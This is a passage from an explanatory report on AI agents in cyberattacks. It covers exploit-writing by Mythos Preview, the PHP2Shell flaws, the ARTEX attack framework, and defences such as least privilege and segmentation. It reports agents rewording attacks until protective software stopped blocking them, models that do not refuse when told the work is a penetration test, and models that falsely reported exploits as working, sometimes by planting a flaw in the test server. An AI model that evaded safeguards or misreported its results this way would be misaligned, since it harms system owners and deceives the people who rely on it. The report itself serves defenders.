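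Automatic protection is weaker when no one monitors it. In *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), which tested six AI systems, some agents altered their attack programs until the protective software on a machine no longer blocked them. A person who saw the first blocked attempt could have stopped the later versions by disconnecting the machine.

The same study tested breaking in separately from extending access once inside. The best performer, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, solved 16.1 per cent of the tasks that involved breaking into web applications and 31.7 per cent of those that began with a foothold and required going further. The two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty for other reasons. Still, the gap suggests that the AISI ranges may have skipped the part agents find hardest, since all of them, by design or by accident, let the agent start with some access.

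More specific hints raised the two rates to 33.0 and 46.3 per cent. A person who knows the target well enough to point an agent at the right place may therefore double the agent's chances of getting in. AISI warns that its result on Zero Energy is "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because it did not measure how much a skilled person could help the agent there.

The faster an agent works, the less time defenders have to stop it. Suppose security staff have a 5 per cent chance in each hour of noticing an intruder on Zero Energy and shutting it out. An agent that needs 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra, would finish unnoticed about 11 per cent of the time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, the chance rises to 45 per cent, and at the pace of its fastest run it is 76 per cent. At the median times, GPT-6.2 Astra would be about four times as likely to succeed as GPT-6 Astra, even with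 no improvement in hiding. Success rates against an unwatched network do not show this difference when both models win every run.

These figures apply only if somebody is on duty. An agent that started at 6 p.m. on a Friday and took GPT-6.2 Astra's median time would have the administrator's password before 9:30 a.m. on Saturday. The slower GPT-6 Astra would finish by early Sunday afternoon. A company that reads its alerts only on weekdays would not see the first of them until Monday.

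## Whether well-maintained software still holds

Zero Energy was at least ten weeks behind on its updates when GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it, which may be why the attack succeeded. But even fully updated software can have flaws, because a patch removes only a flaw that somebody has already found. In April 2026 an AI model found flaws that skilled people had missed for decades.

### Old flaws in carefully built software

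Carlini and colleagues used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in programs that experts had been reviewing for years. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The flaw let an outsider crash any machine that answered ordinary internet traffic. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that researchers had tested with millions of randomly generated files. A third flaw, 17 years old, was in FreeBSD, another operating system, and gave an outsider complete control of any machine running a common file-sharing service.

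The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first scored each file from one to five for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Separate agents then took one file each, starting with the highest scores. Each agent read the code for possible flaws and ran the program to check them. A final agent discarded reports that were wrong or trivial.

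The search that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the total is a fairer measure of the cost.

Carlini and colleagues attribute much of the success to scale. Agents can look at every important file, while a person looking for flaws has to choose where to look and may skip a file on the assumption that "obviously someone would have checked that before".

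Outsiders could check only a small part of this in April, because over 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic kept the details secret. It published digital fingerprints of some reports so it can later prove it had them at the time. It also hired security professionals to check the findings by hand. They gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of 198 reports.

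### From a flaw to a working exploit

A real flaw can be of little use to an attacker, and the results that Carlini and colleagues published vary a good deal in how useful the flaws would be.

| Software | What the flaw or flaws allowed | Working exploit by Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBSD | Crashing a machine from the internet | Only to crash it, not to take it over |
| FreeBSD | Full control from the internet | Yes, with no human help |
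| FFmpeg | Writing a few bytes in the wrong part of memory | None reported; the researchers expected it to be difficult |
| A virtual machine monitor, which keeps a cloud company's customers apart | Writing to memory outside the customer's own area | No |
| Linux kernel, attacked from another machine | Writing to memory that should be off limits | No, after several thousand scans |
| Linux kernel, attacked from a user's account | Full control of the machine | Yes, in nearly a dozen cases |

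Software makers usually add protections that stop attackers from exploiting memory errors. Two of these were missing for the faulty FreeBSD code. The build settings left one out for that code, and FreeBSD does not place its kernel at a random position in memory. Linux's extra layers of protection kept the model out when it attacked from another machine, so careful engineering did make a difference, though later models may do better.

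The FreeBSD researchers say that from the source code alone, they might have thought the usual protections would make the flaw harmless. They learned otherwise only because the model wrote a working exploit. A software maker who ranks flaws by how dangerous they look may therefore put off fixing a serious one.

Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs websites' code, and the model produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 in the same experiment. These tests left out the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed at least one more flaw. But in a separate case, the researchers and the model worked together to combine a browser exploit with a way out of the sandbox and a flaw in the operating system. The resulting web page would have given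 an attacker control of any visitor's machine.

### Whether the claims were overstated

Anthropic sells the model it was praising, and critics soon questioned how new its abilities were. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* points out that the security startup AISLE tested eight open-weight models on the FreeBSD flaw and all of them detected it, including one that cost eleven cents per million tokens. The security firm Calif also exploited the flaw with the older Opus 4.6, three days after FreeBSD patched it.

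Neither result quite matches what Mythos Preview did. A tester who already knows where a flaw is can show a model the right code, whereas Mythos Preview had searched hundreds of files. Carlini and colleagues say Opus 4.6 needed human guidance to write its exploit.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates the two skills in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It built a single index from about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits.

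Epoch's conclusion about finding flaws is much less certain. It counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations recorded, and the total was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. A better model could explain the increase, but so could more searching, because Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million of free use. The organisations might have found many of the same flaws if they had spent as much on searching with older models.

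Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this doubt. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools to search the code for flaws, and the code is among the most heavily checked in the world. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

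Epoch concludes that the claims were more than hype. It says that if such a model were widely available, owners would have to patch much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks. It bases this mainly on the model's ability to write exploits, which matters even when a flaw is already public.

### The race after a patch

Harrow Freight's website runs on software that other people maintain. Each patch they release is also what Carlini and colleagues call "a roadmap to the bug", so an unpatched machine is protected only until somebody writes an exploit.

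Suppose a maker releases a patch at 9 a.m. on Monday and Harrow installs it at 9 a.m. on Thursday. If an expert needs two weeks to write an exploit, Harrow has patched well before the exploit is ready, but if an agent needs eight hours, Harrow is exposed for 64 hours even though it patched just as quickly.

Anthropic tested this by giving Mythos Preview a list of 100 older Linux flaws, from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 as potentially exploitable and succeeded with more than half of those, with no help after the first instruction. These exploits worked only for someone who already had an account on the machine, and the two Anthropic described in detail also needed a permission that most hardened machines don't grant. Exploit_agent later did the same kind of work against real websites.

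Makers can share a fix privately with some owners before they publish it. The agreement to keep quiet until a set date is called an embargo. It shortens the time those owners are exposed after the fix is published, but each person who knows about the flaw might leak it.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the makers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, released emergency patches for two flaws, soon known together as PHP2Shell. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the flaws let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in, "under the right conditions".

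*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside audit had found one of the flaws in 2024. The developers could not agree on a fix because each option risked breaking existing software or opening new weaknesses. Nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, so a fix did not seem urgent, and work on it stalled repeatedly. In August 2026, an outside review by AI companies caused alarm. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the team at Calif with building working exploits, partly with AI.

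For at least one of the flaws, people had seen a problem in 2024 and judged it tolerable, but working exploits in 2026 showed that it was not. OpenAI's statement that frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did, reported in *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), therefore slightly overstates AI's role in discovering that flaw and may understate its role in exploiting it. This fits Epoch's view that AI has advanced more clearly at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

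#### Before the patch

The biggest hosting companies received the fixes early, and Whittaker judges that the embargo largely held, though it did not hold completely. Amazon runs decoy servers (honeypots) to attract attackers and record what they do. In a statement quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), Amazon said that one of these servers had recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the patches. More attempts followed from about 02:00 UTC on 21 October, twelve hours before the embargo was due to end.

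Whittaker thinks some highly skilled attackers had either stolen details of the flaws or found them independently. Amazon could not tell whether any of these early attempts would have worked on a real system.

#### Exploits that did not work

*There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* (Taylor, 2026) reports that thousands of exploits appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within about ten hours of the news, and that they failed against a standard installation of PHP. Many of the people who wrote them seem to have trusted a language model's incorrect report that the exploit worked. In some cases, the model had added a severe vulnerability to the test server and exploited that instead.

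Security companies had trouble telling these attempts from real danger. Sophos reported a successful attack and then withdrew the report. On 23 October, Greig (2026) wrote in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* that dozens of experts had seen no attempt succeed. Several credited address space layout randomisation (ASLR), a hard barrier that places the contents of ordinary programs at random locations in memory, as KASLR does for the kernel.

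It held for only a few days. The security company VulnCheck had already developed a way past it and described the work as "far from trivial". Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, expected the difficulty to give defenders a little more time but thought nobody could predict how much.

Defenders needed that time, because few systems appeared to be patched. On 22 October, a day after the patch, the scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on the internet running affected versions and about one million, or roughly 2 per cent of the total, running a fixed release. The true share of patched systems was probably higher, because a hosting company can repair a program without changing the version number that a scanner sees. Other people were scanning too, and Hutchins warned that several attackers probably had lists of unpatched systems ready for the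 first exploit that worked.

#### A server anyone could attack

In *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*, Pavur (2026) tried to find out whether unskilled people with AI could exploit the flaws. Pavur put the key to $500 in bitcoin on a vulnerable server that cost $2.50 a month, took down the firewall, and invited readers of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, to steal the bitcoin.

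Tens of thousands of people tried to get the key. In the roughly ten hours for which Pavur had good records, the server received more than 13 million requests, and about 20,000 internet addresses did more than look at the home page. Two people managed to start the program that could reveal the key, and one got the key out with an exploit written for that server's setup. Pavur concludes that the flaws could be exploited in the real world, but not yet by unskilled attackers with AI.

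However, the number of attackers may have protected the server. According to Steve Bagley, as summarised in Tsai's post, an attacker has to reach the same "slot" on the server several times, and other visitors' requests upset the order in which slots are used. The thousands of people attacking at once got in each other's way, so a quiet site like Harrow's could be easier to break into. Anyone who already had a reliable exploit might also have saved it for something worth more than $500. The experiment is good evidence that most people could not do this in a day, but much weaker evidence about what a patient attacker could do.

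#### Confirmed break-ins

Successful attacks came within days. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded one on a decoy server running an up-to-date type of installation that lacked only the new patch. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) says the monitoring company GreyNoise had seen at least six by 29 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers reached scrambled passwords and the secrets behind login codes at a European government body, and that there were signs they had used AI agents.

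*Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026), by the security company Dream Research, describes the best-documented campaign. The attackers, whom Dream believes to be Chinese, began with a list of about 19,000 firewalls from one large maker, whose control pages ran on PHP. They narrowed the list to 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Dream says they took full control of 25 servers, while Greig reports 24 firewalls. Most of the attacks were on 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the patches.

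These attackers got into about one in ten of the systems on their final list, a far higher success rate than the crowd had against Pavur's server. Their preparation probably explains much of the difference. Websites vary in how they are set up, but firewalls running the same version of the maker's software are nearly identical inside, so the attackers could rehearse on their own copy and then reuse what worked. They also had a second exploit, for a Linux flaw, because the PHP flaws gave them only an account with few rights. This extra layer of protection made the attack take more work but did not stop it.

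The firewalls contained an older version of PHP that the October releases did not cover, so even an owner who wanted to patch at once would have had to wait for a fix from the firewall's maker.

It is unclear how much of this work AI did. Dream found Claude Code on the attackers' machines, along with an AI hacking platform connected to two Chinese models. The style of the roughly 40 scripts suggested that a model had helped write them. But Dream has no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit and does not think the operation was fully autonomous. The campaign is therefore better evidence of how fast a prepared attacker can now exploit a patched flaw than of what agents can do alone.

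### What a count of zero-days can show

PHP is a single case. Across all software, Google's threat researchers counted an average of eight zero-days a month that attackers exploited in 2025, and 22 in August 2026.

Chance alone is a poor explanation for the rise. If attackers' zero-days came to light independently, at a steady average of eight a month, a month with 22 or more would happen about once in 30,000 months. Such months are less rare than that because zero-days do not come to light independently. A single attacker may use three or four flaws together, and one investigation can reveal them all. One high month is also weaker evidence than several in a row, particularly if somebody picked it out for being high.

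Even a lasting rise would not show that AI found the flaws. Google can count only the attacks that somebody notices, and defenders may be noticing more now that they have AI to help them look. An attacker may also have used a flaw for a year before anyone caught it, so a flaw discovered in August may have been first used long before. The figure also doesn't measure the number of victims. A flaw that a spy used once counts the same as one that a criminal used against thousands of companies.

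The count of exploited zero-days also leaves out flaws that makers find and fix before anyone attacks. The number could therefore rise while software gets safer, if defenders were finding flaws even faster than attackers. It could also fall while the danger grows, if attackers found it easier to exploit recently patched flaws. To connect the August figure with AI, researchers would need to know who or what found each of the 22 flaws, and when.

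### Defenders with the same tools

Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview on its Firefox browser. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) reports that the model helped identify 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, described the work as exhausting but hopeful. He wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

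Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that Mozilla's official list of security fixes credits Claude on only three entries. The list can still be consistent with 271 vulnerabilities, because one entry can cover many flaws and software makers do not always list each flaw they find internally as a separate entry. However, outsiders cannot tell from the list how many of the 271 an attacker could have used.

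The British government has also scanned its own code with AI. Owners who do this have some advantages over attackers. They have the source code, they can test it without hiding, and one fix protects every machine that receives it.

But fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. In April Anthropic was holding its reports until people had checked them, to avoid swamping the volunteers who maintain much open-source software. Whittaker, citing Reuters, writes that reports to the PHP Foundation are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. Mozilla could tell its engineers to drop other work, but many smaller projects have no staff to reassign.

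### What a proof covers

Formal verification can show, within limits, that a program has no flaws left, which searching for flaws can never do, whether people or agents do the searching. Somebody states exactly what the program must or must not do, then writes a mathematical proof that it always complies. Separate software, called a proof checker, checks every step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

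A proof can cover every possible value of an input at once, even when there are too many to test one by one. A 16-byte input, for example, has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

Proofs used to require too much effort to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years of expert work. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude first had to patch bugs it found in some of them.

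One of the proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V, a family of computer chips, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. It rules out only memory errors, so the code could still give a wrong answer or show private data to the wrong person. If a developer changes the code, somebody has to check that the proof still holds.

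A proof of this kind would have helped a great deal in FreeBSD, where a memory error gave outsiders control. It would not have fixed the Hugging Face account that had too many rights, because the software was granting exactly the access someone had configured. Likewise, a verified login page at Harrow would still accept a dispatcher's stolen password.

People can also state the wrong property. If Harrow's developers prove that only logged-in customers can see parcel records, but forget to require that customers see only their own, the proof checker will accept a program that shows every customer everyone's records. Proofs are still about as close to a permanent hard barrier as software gets, because they can remove whole classes of flaws from the parts of a system they cover, so that an attacker has to look for a way in through everything else.

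### Who gains in the end

In October 2025, Adkins and colleagues warned that the balance could tip towards attackers. They could already point to an agent from the company XBOW, which earlier that year had topped the American rankings on HackerOne, a site where people report vulnerabilities to companies, after submitting more than a thousand reports. They also thought that AI might give defenders abilities nobody could yet foresee.

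Writing six months later, Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run. They compare language models with fuzzers, programs that feed random data to software until it crashes. When fuzzers became widely used, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws. Attackers did, but developers now routinely use fuzzers to protect important open-source software. Carlini and colleagues think models will also become a standard defense once developers use them to fix flaws before releasing new code. They admit that attackers could have the advantage in the short term and that the transition may be "tumultuous".

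The comparison with fuzzers is only partly reassuring. A fuzzer finds a crash, and a person then has to work out how to exploit it, but Mythos Preview can do both. Epoch found the clearest jump in exploit development, the stage that used to slow attackers down most.

Fixing flaws protects a program more when attackers tend to find the same flaws as defenders. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and its maker finds and fixes 90 of them. If an attacker's agent has a 50 per cent chance of finding each of the other ten, it will miss them all only about once in a thousand searches (0.5¹⁰), so the fixes hardly help. If the attacker instead uses a model similar to the maker's, which missed those ten flaws, its chance of finding each might be only 2 per cent, and it would find none about 82 per cent of the time. If the program's layers also force the attacker to combine two flaws, the chance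 of success falls from 18 per cent to under 2 per cent.

Earlier tools seem to have found nearly every flaw in curl that Mythos Preview could, which suggests that thorough developers can leave little for an attacker with a similar model to find. But decades of careful human review of OpenBSD had missed dozens of flaws that a better tool could find. A new model may therefore find flaws even in software already cleared of those the previous model could detect, and whoever uses it first has the advantage. For this reason, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers before models with similar abilities became widely available.

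A head start helps defenders only if they can use it. Firefox has paid engineers, and most of its users get updates automatically. But the owners of the firewalls in Dream's report could not replace an old component, and the owner of Harrow's trade-fair machine had forgotten about it. Defenders may well manage to protect browsers and large cloud services but fail to protect old devices and neglected servers. In that case, Adkins and colleagues would be right about some organisations and Holley about others.

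### The cost of patching in a hurry

Everyone in this dispute wants faster patching, but a patch can cause damage. In November 2026 an outage hit computer systems at the US National Security Agency. The Associated Press reported that the director of national intelligence attributed the outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

The PHP developers had feared something similar when they put off choosing a repair. When the patches came, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution, including many that nobody had attacked. Adkins and colleagues foresee organisations going further and writing their own patches instead of waiting for the software's maker. This would be quicker, but it would raise doubts about whether the patches were correct and worked with everything else, and about who was liable if they did not.

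Harrow can roughly compare the two risks. Suppose an urgent update has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the dispatch system for a day, while a break-in would stop it for 20 days. Installing the update immediately would then cause an average of 0.01 days of downtime. If a week of testing would prevent this, waiting would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a break-in by less than 0.05 percentage points. A week is almost certainly too long for a flaw in the public tracking site when exploits appear within hours, but it may be fine for a flaw in a machine that no outsider can reach.

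As AI finds more flaws, Harrow would need more urgent updates and lose more time to faulty ones. With ten urgent updates a month, it would lose about one day a year, and with a hundred, about one day a month. It could reduce the damage by updating a few machines first and watching them for an hour, but the rest would stay exposed for an hour longer.

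## Firewalls, passwords and divided networks

Patches and proofs do not stop an attacker who logs in with a stolen password, so owners also need defences that control access. In the autumn of 2026, many attackers used the same tool to try to get past such defences.

### How attackers have used ARTEX

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing, in July 2026. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents works out the commands and runs them. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so the operator has to connect one. According to the FBI's 13 November alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers mostly choose DeepSeek's cheaper models, which don't seem to refuse when the operator presents the work as a penetration test.

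The developer intended ARTEX for authorised testing and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. By then others had copied and adapted it. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 8,427 control consoles exposed to the internet, about 90 per cent of which first appeared after the withdrawal. This is a count of internet addresses, so it does not show how many attackers there are or how many operators have permission to test.

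The FBI lists targets in financial services, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, they took roughly 67,000 people's personal information from financial institutions.

The size of another case is less clear. Attackers compromised a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. According to the FBI's alert, this gave them access to more than 2,250 customer environments. A copy of the alert published six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins to those environments. The later wording may be a correction, so it is safer to treat the 2,250 as targets than as victims.

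Most of these attackers seem to be using familiar methods faster. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have used the tool to speed up their existing work, including attacks on credentials. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), guidance for defenders published on 30 October, presents machine-speed intrusions as a new paradigm. But Google wrote in its November report that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", and gave compromised credentials and unpatched systems as examples (quoted in Markovic, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, 2026). Google sees speed and scale as the new problem.

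Attacks with other tools fit this description. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* describes campaigns that relied on web-server intrusions and stolen cloud credentials. Ankura, a consultancy, summarises a report on JadePuffer, a ransomware operation run by an agent. The agent got in through an internet-exposed server with a flaw catalogued in 2025.

Of the 15 ways in that the FBI lists, five depend on weak, leaked or stolen credentials or on trust between organisations. The other ten are flaws or missing checks in websites and web services, and a company that only protected its passwords would leave them open. Todd's description of AI attackers in *FBI ARTEX Alert* as "logging in, not breaking in" is therefore only partly right. The FBI does not give figures for how often attackers used each way in, so credentials could still account for most of the intrusions.

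### What a firewall blocks

Harrow's firewall checks each connection against a set of rules and refuses any that the rules do not allow, whether a person or an agent is trying to connect. If no rule lets outsiders reach the customer database, an outside agent's attempts will all fail, however many it makes, unless the rules contain a mistake or the firewall itself has a flaw.

The firewall helps much less with the parcel-tracking site, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in the site uses the same kind of connection as a customer. Some firewalls also inspect the content of each request and block those that look like attacks, but an agent can reword a blocked request and try again. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), which uses the US government's current term for AI, lists rapid changes to failed requests as a sign that an agent is at work.

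Blocking an attacker's IP address doesn't help much either. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, describe a campaign they link, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations. The operator sent almost every request through a different home or internet-provider IP address, and used more than 220 addresses against one target. If Harrow blocked one address, the agent would already be using another.

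A list of permitted addresses works much better than a list of forbidden ones. If the control page for Harrow's backups accepts connections only from the company's private network, an agent gains nothing by switching between outside addresses. The FBI recommends restricting administrators' pages this way. The attackers who took over firewalls through the PHP flaws in October would probably have failed if outsiders had been unable to reach the control pages. Restricting Harrow's tracking site the same way would shut out customers.

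### Passwords and second factors

With a second login factor, such as a code from a phone or a physical key, a stolen password is no longer enough to get in. This is especially useful against agents, which can easily try long lists of leaked passwords.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 leaked passwords, of which 20 still work. If every account requires a second factor the agent cannot supply, it gets into none. If one account in 20 is exempt, perhaps because an old program cannot handle the extra step, the agent can expect to get into one.

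Login software can also have flaws. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group disclosed a zero-day that let attackers skip the second login factor in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. Criminals had planned to use it against many victims at once, but Google worked with the software's maker to disrupt the plan and may have prevented any attacks.

The attacker still needed a valid username and password, so the flaw was enough for a break-in only if a customer's passwords had already leaked. For those customers, the second factor had been the only thing keeping the attacker out.

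Google is highly confident that the criminals used an AI model both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. Its published evidence includes tutorial-like explanations in the code and a severity score that the model seems to have invented. This is better evidence that a model wrote the exploit than that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit.

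Still, a model might well find this kind of flaw. A developer had written an exception into the login code that made the program trust something it should have checked. Nothing crashes when an attacker uses such an exception, so a fuzzer has nothing to detect. A model can read the code, work out what the developer meant the login check to do, and notice that the exception defeats it.

Some attackers can avoid the second factor even when it has no flaw. After a login, a website usually gives the user's browser a token so the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. Someone who steals the token may be able to use the account without logging in. Attackers also try to reset passwords, and a careless reset process can let them replace both the password and the second factor.

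Credentials used by programs are a bigger gap. The program that prints Harrow's shipping labels at 5 a.m. can't wait for someone to approve its login on a phone, so it logs in with only a key. The FBI warns that attackers are taking over such machine accounts because the accounts' activity blends into normal business. It advises replacing permanent keys with short-lived tokens that allow only a specific task.

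If an agent needs three hours to gain privileged access, a stolen token that lasts a day gives it plenty of time. A token that expires after 15 minutes would probably interrupt the attack, unless the agent could use the same stolen access to request another.

Attackers can also use stolen credentials to fund further attacks. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports on an operation that Amazon investigated, in which attackers used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI models. They then used the stolen accounts to run the models that searched for more credentials, so the victims paid for the search.

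### How far one credential can take an agent

Least privilege becomes more important when agents can quickly find out what a credential allows. The FBI observed agents testing the permissions of stolen cloud credentials, with each check taking less than a second. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes an intrusion in which the attacker's software made 56 requests in 141 milliseconds. The whole intrusion lasted 16 days and involved eight identities in four cloud accounts, so fast requests do not always mean a fast attack. But a company can no longer count on intruders overlooking a permission that its own staff have forgotten.

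McCarthy and Ramati, of the cloud security company Wiz, describe how one of the campaign's many attempts succeeded. The attacker began with stolen credentials for the system where the victim kept its private code. Another system, which automatically built and tested that code, had permission to act in the victim's cloud, and the attacker used this permission to collect more secrets.

In parallel, the attacker used a token stolen from an application to take over the machine the application ran on. That machine held tokens for other programs, and the attacker used one of them to gain control of the whole cluster. This second route would have failed at the first step if the application had lacked the right to start highly privileged programs.

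Wiz sells protection against such attacks, and McCarthy and Ramati do not say how many similar attempts failed. The case is still a useful example because the attacker relied largely on permissions the victim had granted, which installing updates faster would not have removed.

In May, Google thought leading models still struggled with the complicated rules about who may do what in a large company, but some models can now handle at least part of these rules. The five-step route a model found through the AI Security Institute's research platform is good evidence, because the institute's engineers could check each step.

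The AI Security Institute tried three methods. When a model only read the platform's source code, it produced the most reports of serious problems, but many were exaggerated or wrong. Some described deliberate design choices, and others described problems that another part of the system already prevented. This method was the easiest to start, but it took the most human time because experienced staff had to sort through the reports.

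The other two methods let the model act on a copy of the platform. In one, an agent worked alone, and in the other, a security researcher approved each action and followed up the best leads. Both found the five-step route. It let an ordinary user impersonate others without the victim clicking on anything, and it would have worked on the real platform. The institute spent less than £1,000 on the models for the whole project.

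An organisation that believes its systems are hardened may have checked every setting and still have a route like this, because each step can look harmless by itself. One platform is too little evidence to say how common such routes are. The institute's platform also lets researchers run their own programs, which probably makes its users harder to separate than those at a freight company. But every model the institute used found something worth fixing. An organisation that has never run a similar test from an ordinary employee's account has little reason to be confident about its internal barriers.

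### The same key in two networks

Suppose Harrow has 40 machines, and an agent has stolen the key that the label-printing program uses to log in to one of them, the label server. In a flat network, every machine can connect to every other. Harrow could instead divide the network by sorting the machines into five groups and blocking all connections between groups except the label server's parcel lookups in the customer database.

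| Group | Machines | Others the agent can connect to in the flat network | Others it can connect to in the divided network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dispatch, including the label server | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Office computers | 20 | 20 | None |
| Payroll and contracts | 4 | 4 | None |
| Customer database | 2 | 2 | 1, for parcel lookups only |
| Backups and administration | 6 | 6 | None |
| Total | 40 | 39 | 8 |

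If the key works only on the label server, the agent controls one machine in either network and needs another flaw or credential to get into any other machine it can connect to. If each of the other machines has a one in ten chance of having a weakness the agent can use, the agent has about a 34 per cent chance of getting into at least one of the four payroll machines in the flat network (1 − 0.9⁴). In the divided network it cannot try, because no machine in the dispatch group can connect to payroll.

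If someone saved time by giving the key administrator rights on all 40 machines, the agent could log in to all of them in the flat network without finding a flaw. In the divided network, it could log in only to the eight dispatch machines.

| What the stolen key allows | Machines the agent controls at once, flat | Machines it controls at once, divided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Login to the label server only | 1 | 1 |
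| Administrator's rights everywhere | 40 | 8 |

Least privilege protects Harrow more than segmentation does here, but Harrow needs both. If the agent has only the narrow key but the network is flat, it can still attack 39 machines and may find a better credential on one of them.

A single exception can undo much of the benefit. If the dispatch supervisor's computer can connect to payroll to submit overtime, an agent with the powerful key gets four more machines, or 12 in all. An agent with the narrow key would need a weakness in the supervisor's computer and then another in payroll, so its chance of getting into payroll is about 3.4 per cent, compared with 34 per cent.

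Even the permitted parcel lookups can be dangerous. If the database holds 500,000 customers and the agent requests ten records a second, it can copy everything in about 14 hours without breaking a rule. Harrow could limit the label server to 2,000 lookups a day, if that is more than it ever needs. Copying the whole database would then take 250 days.

Protective software on each machine can add another barrier inside the network. The FBI reports that such software blocked attempts to move to the machines that control logins for an entire network. The FBI also observed agents listing Windows machines that lacked a particular protection program. If Harrow protected 38 of its 40 machines, an agent could find the other two this way.

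### Why access is hard to refuse

One premise of the reassuring argument is that an attack needs access, which a system's owner can refuse. The intrusions in this section support the claim that attacks need access. Each attacker whose route is known used a credential, a permission or a flaw that the victim could in principle have removed. Refusing access can also stop an agent completely, as a login requirement did with the DeepSeek-driven agent in May.

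But the owner has to block every route that leads to something valuable. Forty machines have 1,560 possible one-way connections between them (40 × 39), not counting the separate services on each machine or the permissions of each account. Nobody at Harrow will judge them one by one. The usual solution is to block everything and then permit what people need. If the rules are too strict, however, the labels don't print and the lorries leave late. An administrator who gets a call about this at 5 a.m. may well permit more than necessary to get the printer working, then forget to undo the change.

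Some machines also need wide access to do their jobs. A backup server has to copy data from every group, so an intruder who controls it may be able to reach all of them. Harrow can protect that server more carefully than the rest, but it can't cut the server off from the machines it backs up.

Other companies hold some of the access too. If Harrow pays an outside firm to manage its backups, a thief who breaks into that firm may reach Harrow through a connection Harrow approved. The FBI warns that agents can map such relationships and use a weaker supplier to get into a better-protected customer. Harrow can limit what the supplier's account may do and require a second login factor, but it cannot patch the supplier's machines. It also cannot always control where credentials end up. Hugging Face, for example, found that its users had left theirs in public.

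The premise is therefore true of almost any single route, but much less reliable for a whole organisation, because an owner can only refuse access that somebody knows about. Harrow would need one list that included the trade-fair machine, the label printer's key and the supervisor's connection to payroll.

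## Detection and response by security staff

Harrow Freight will probably leave something off that list, so it also needs to detect and shut out any intruder who gets in.

### How defenders notice an intruder

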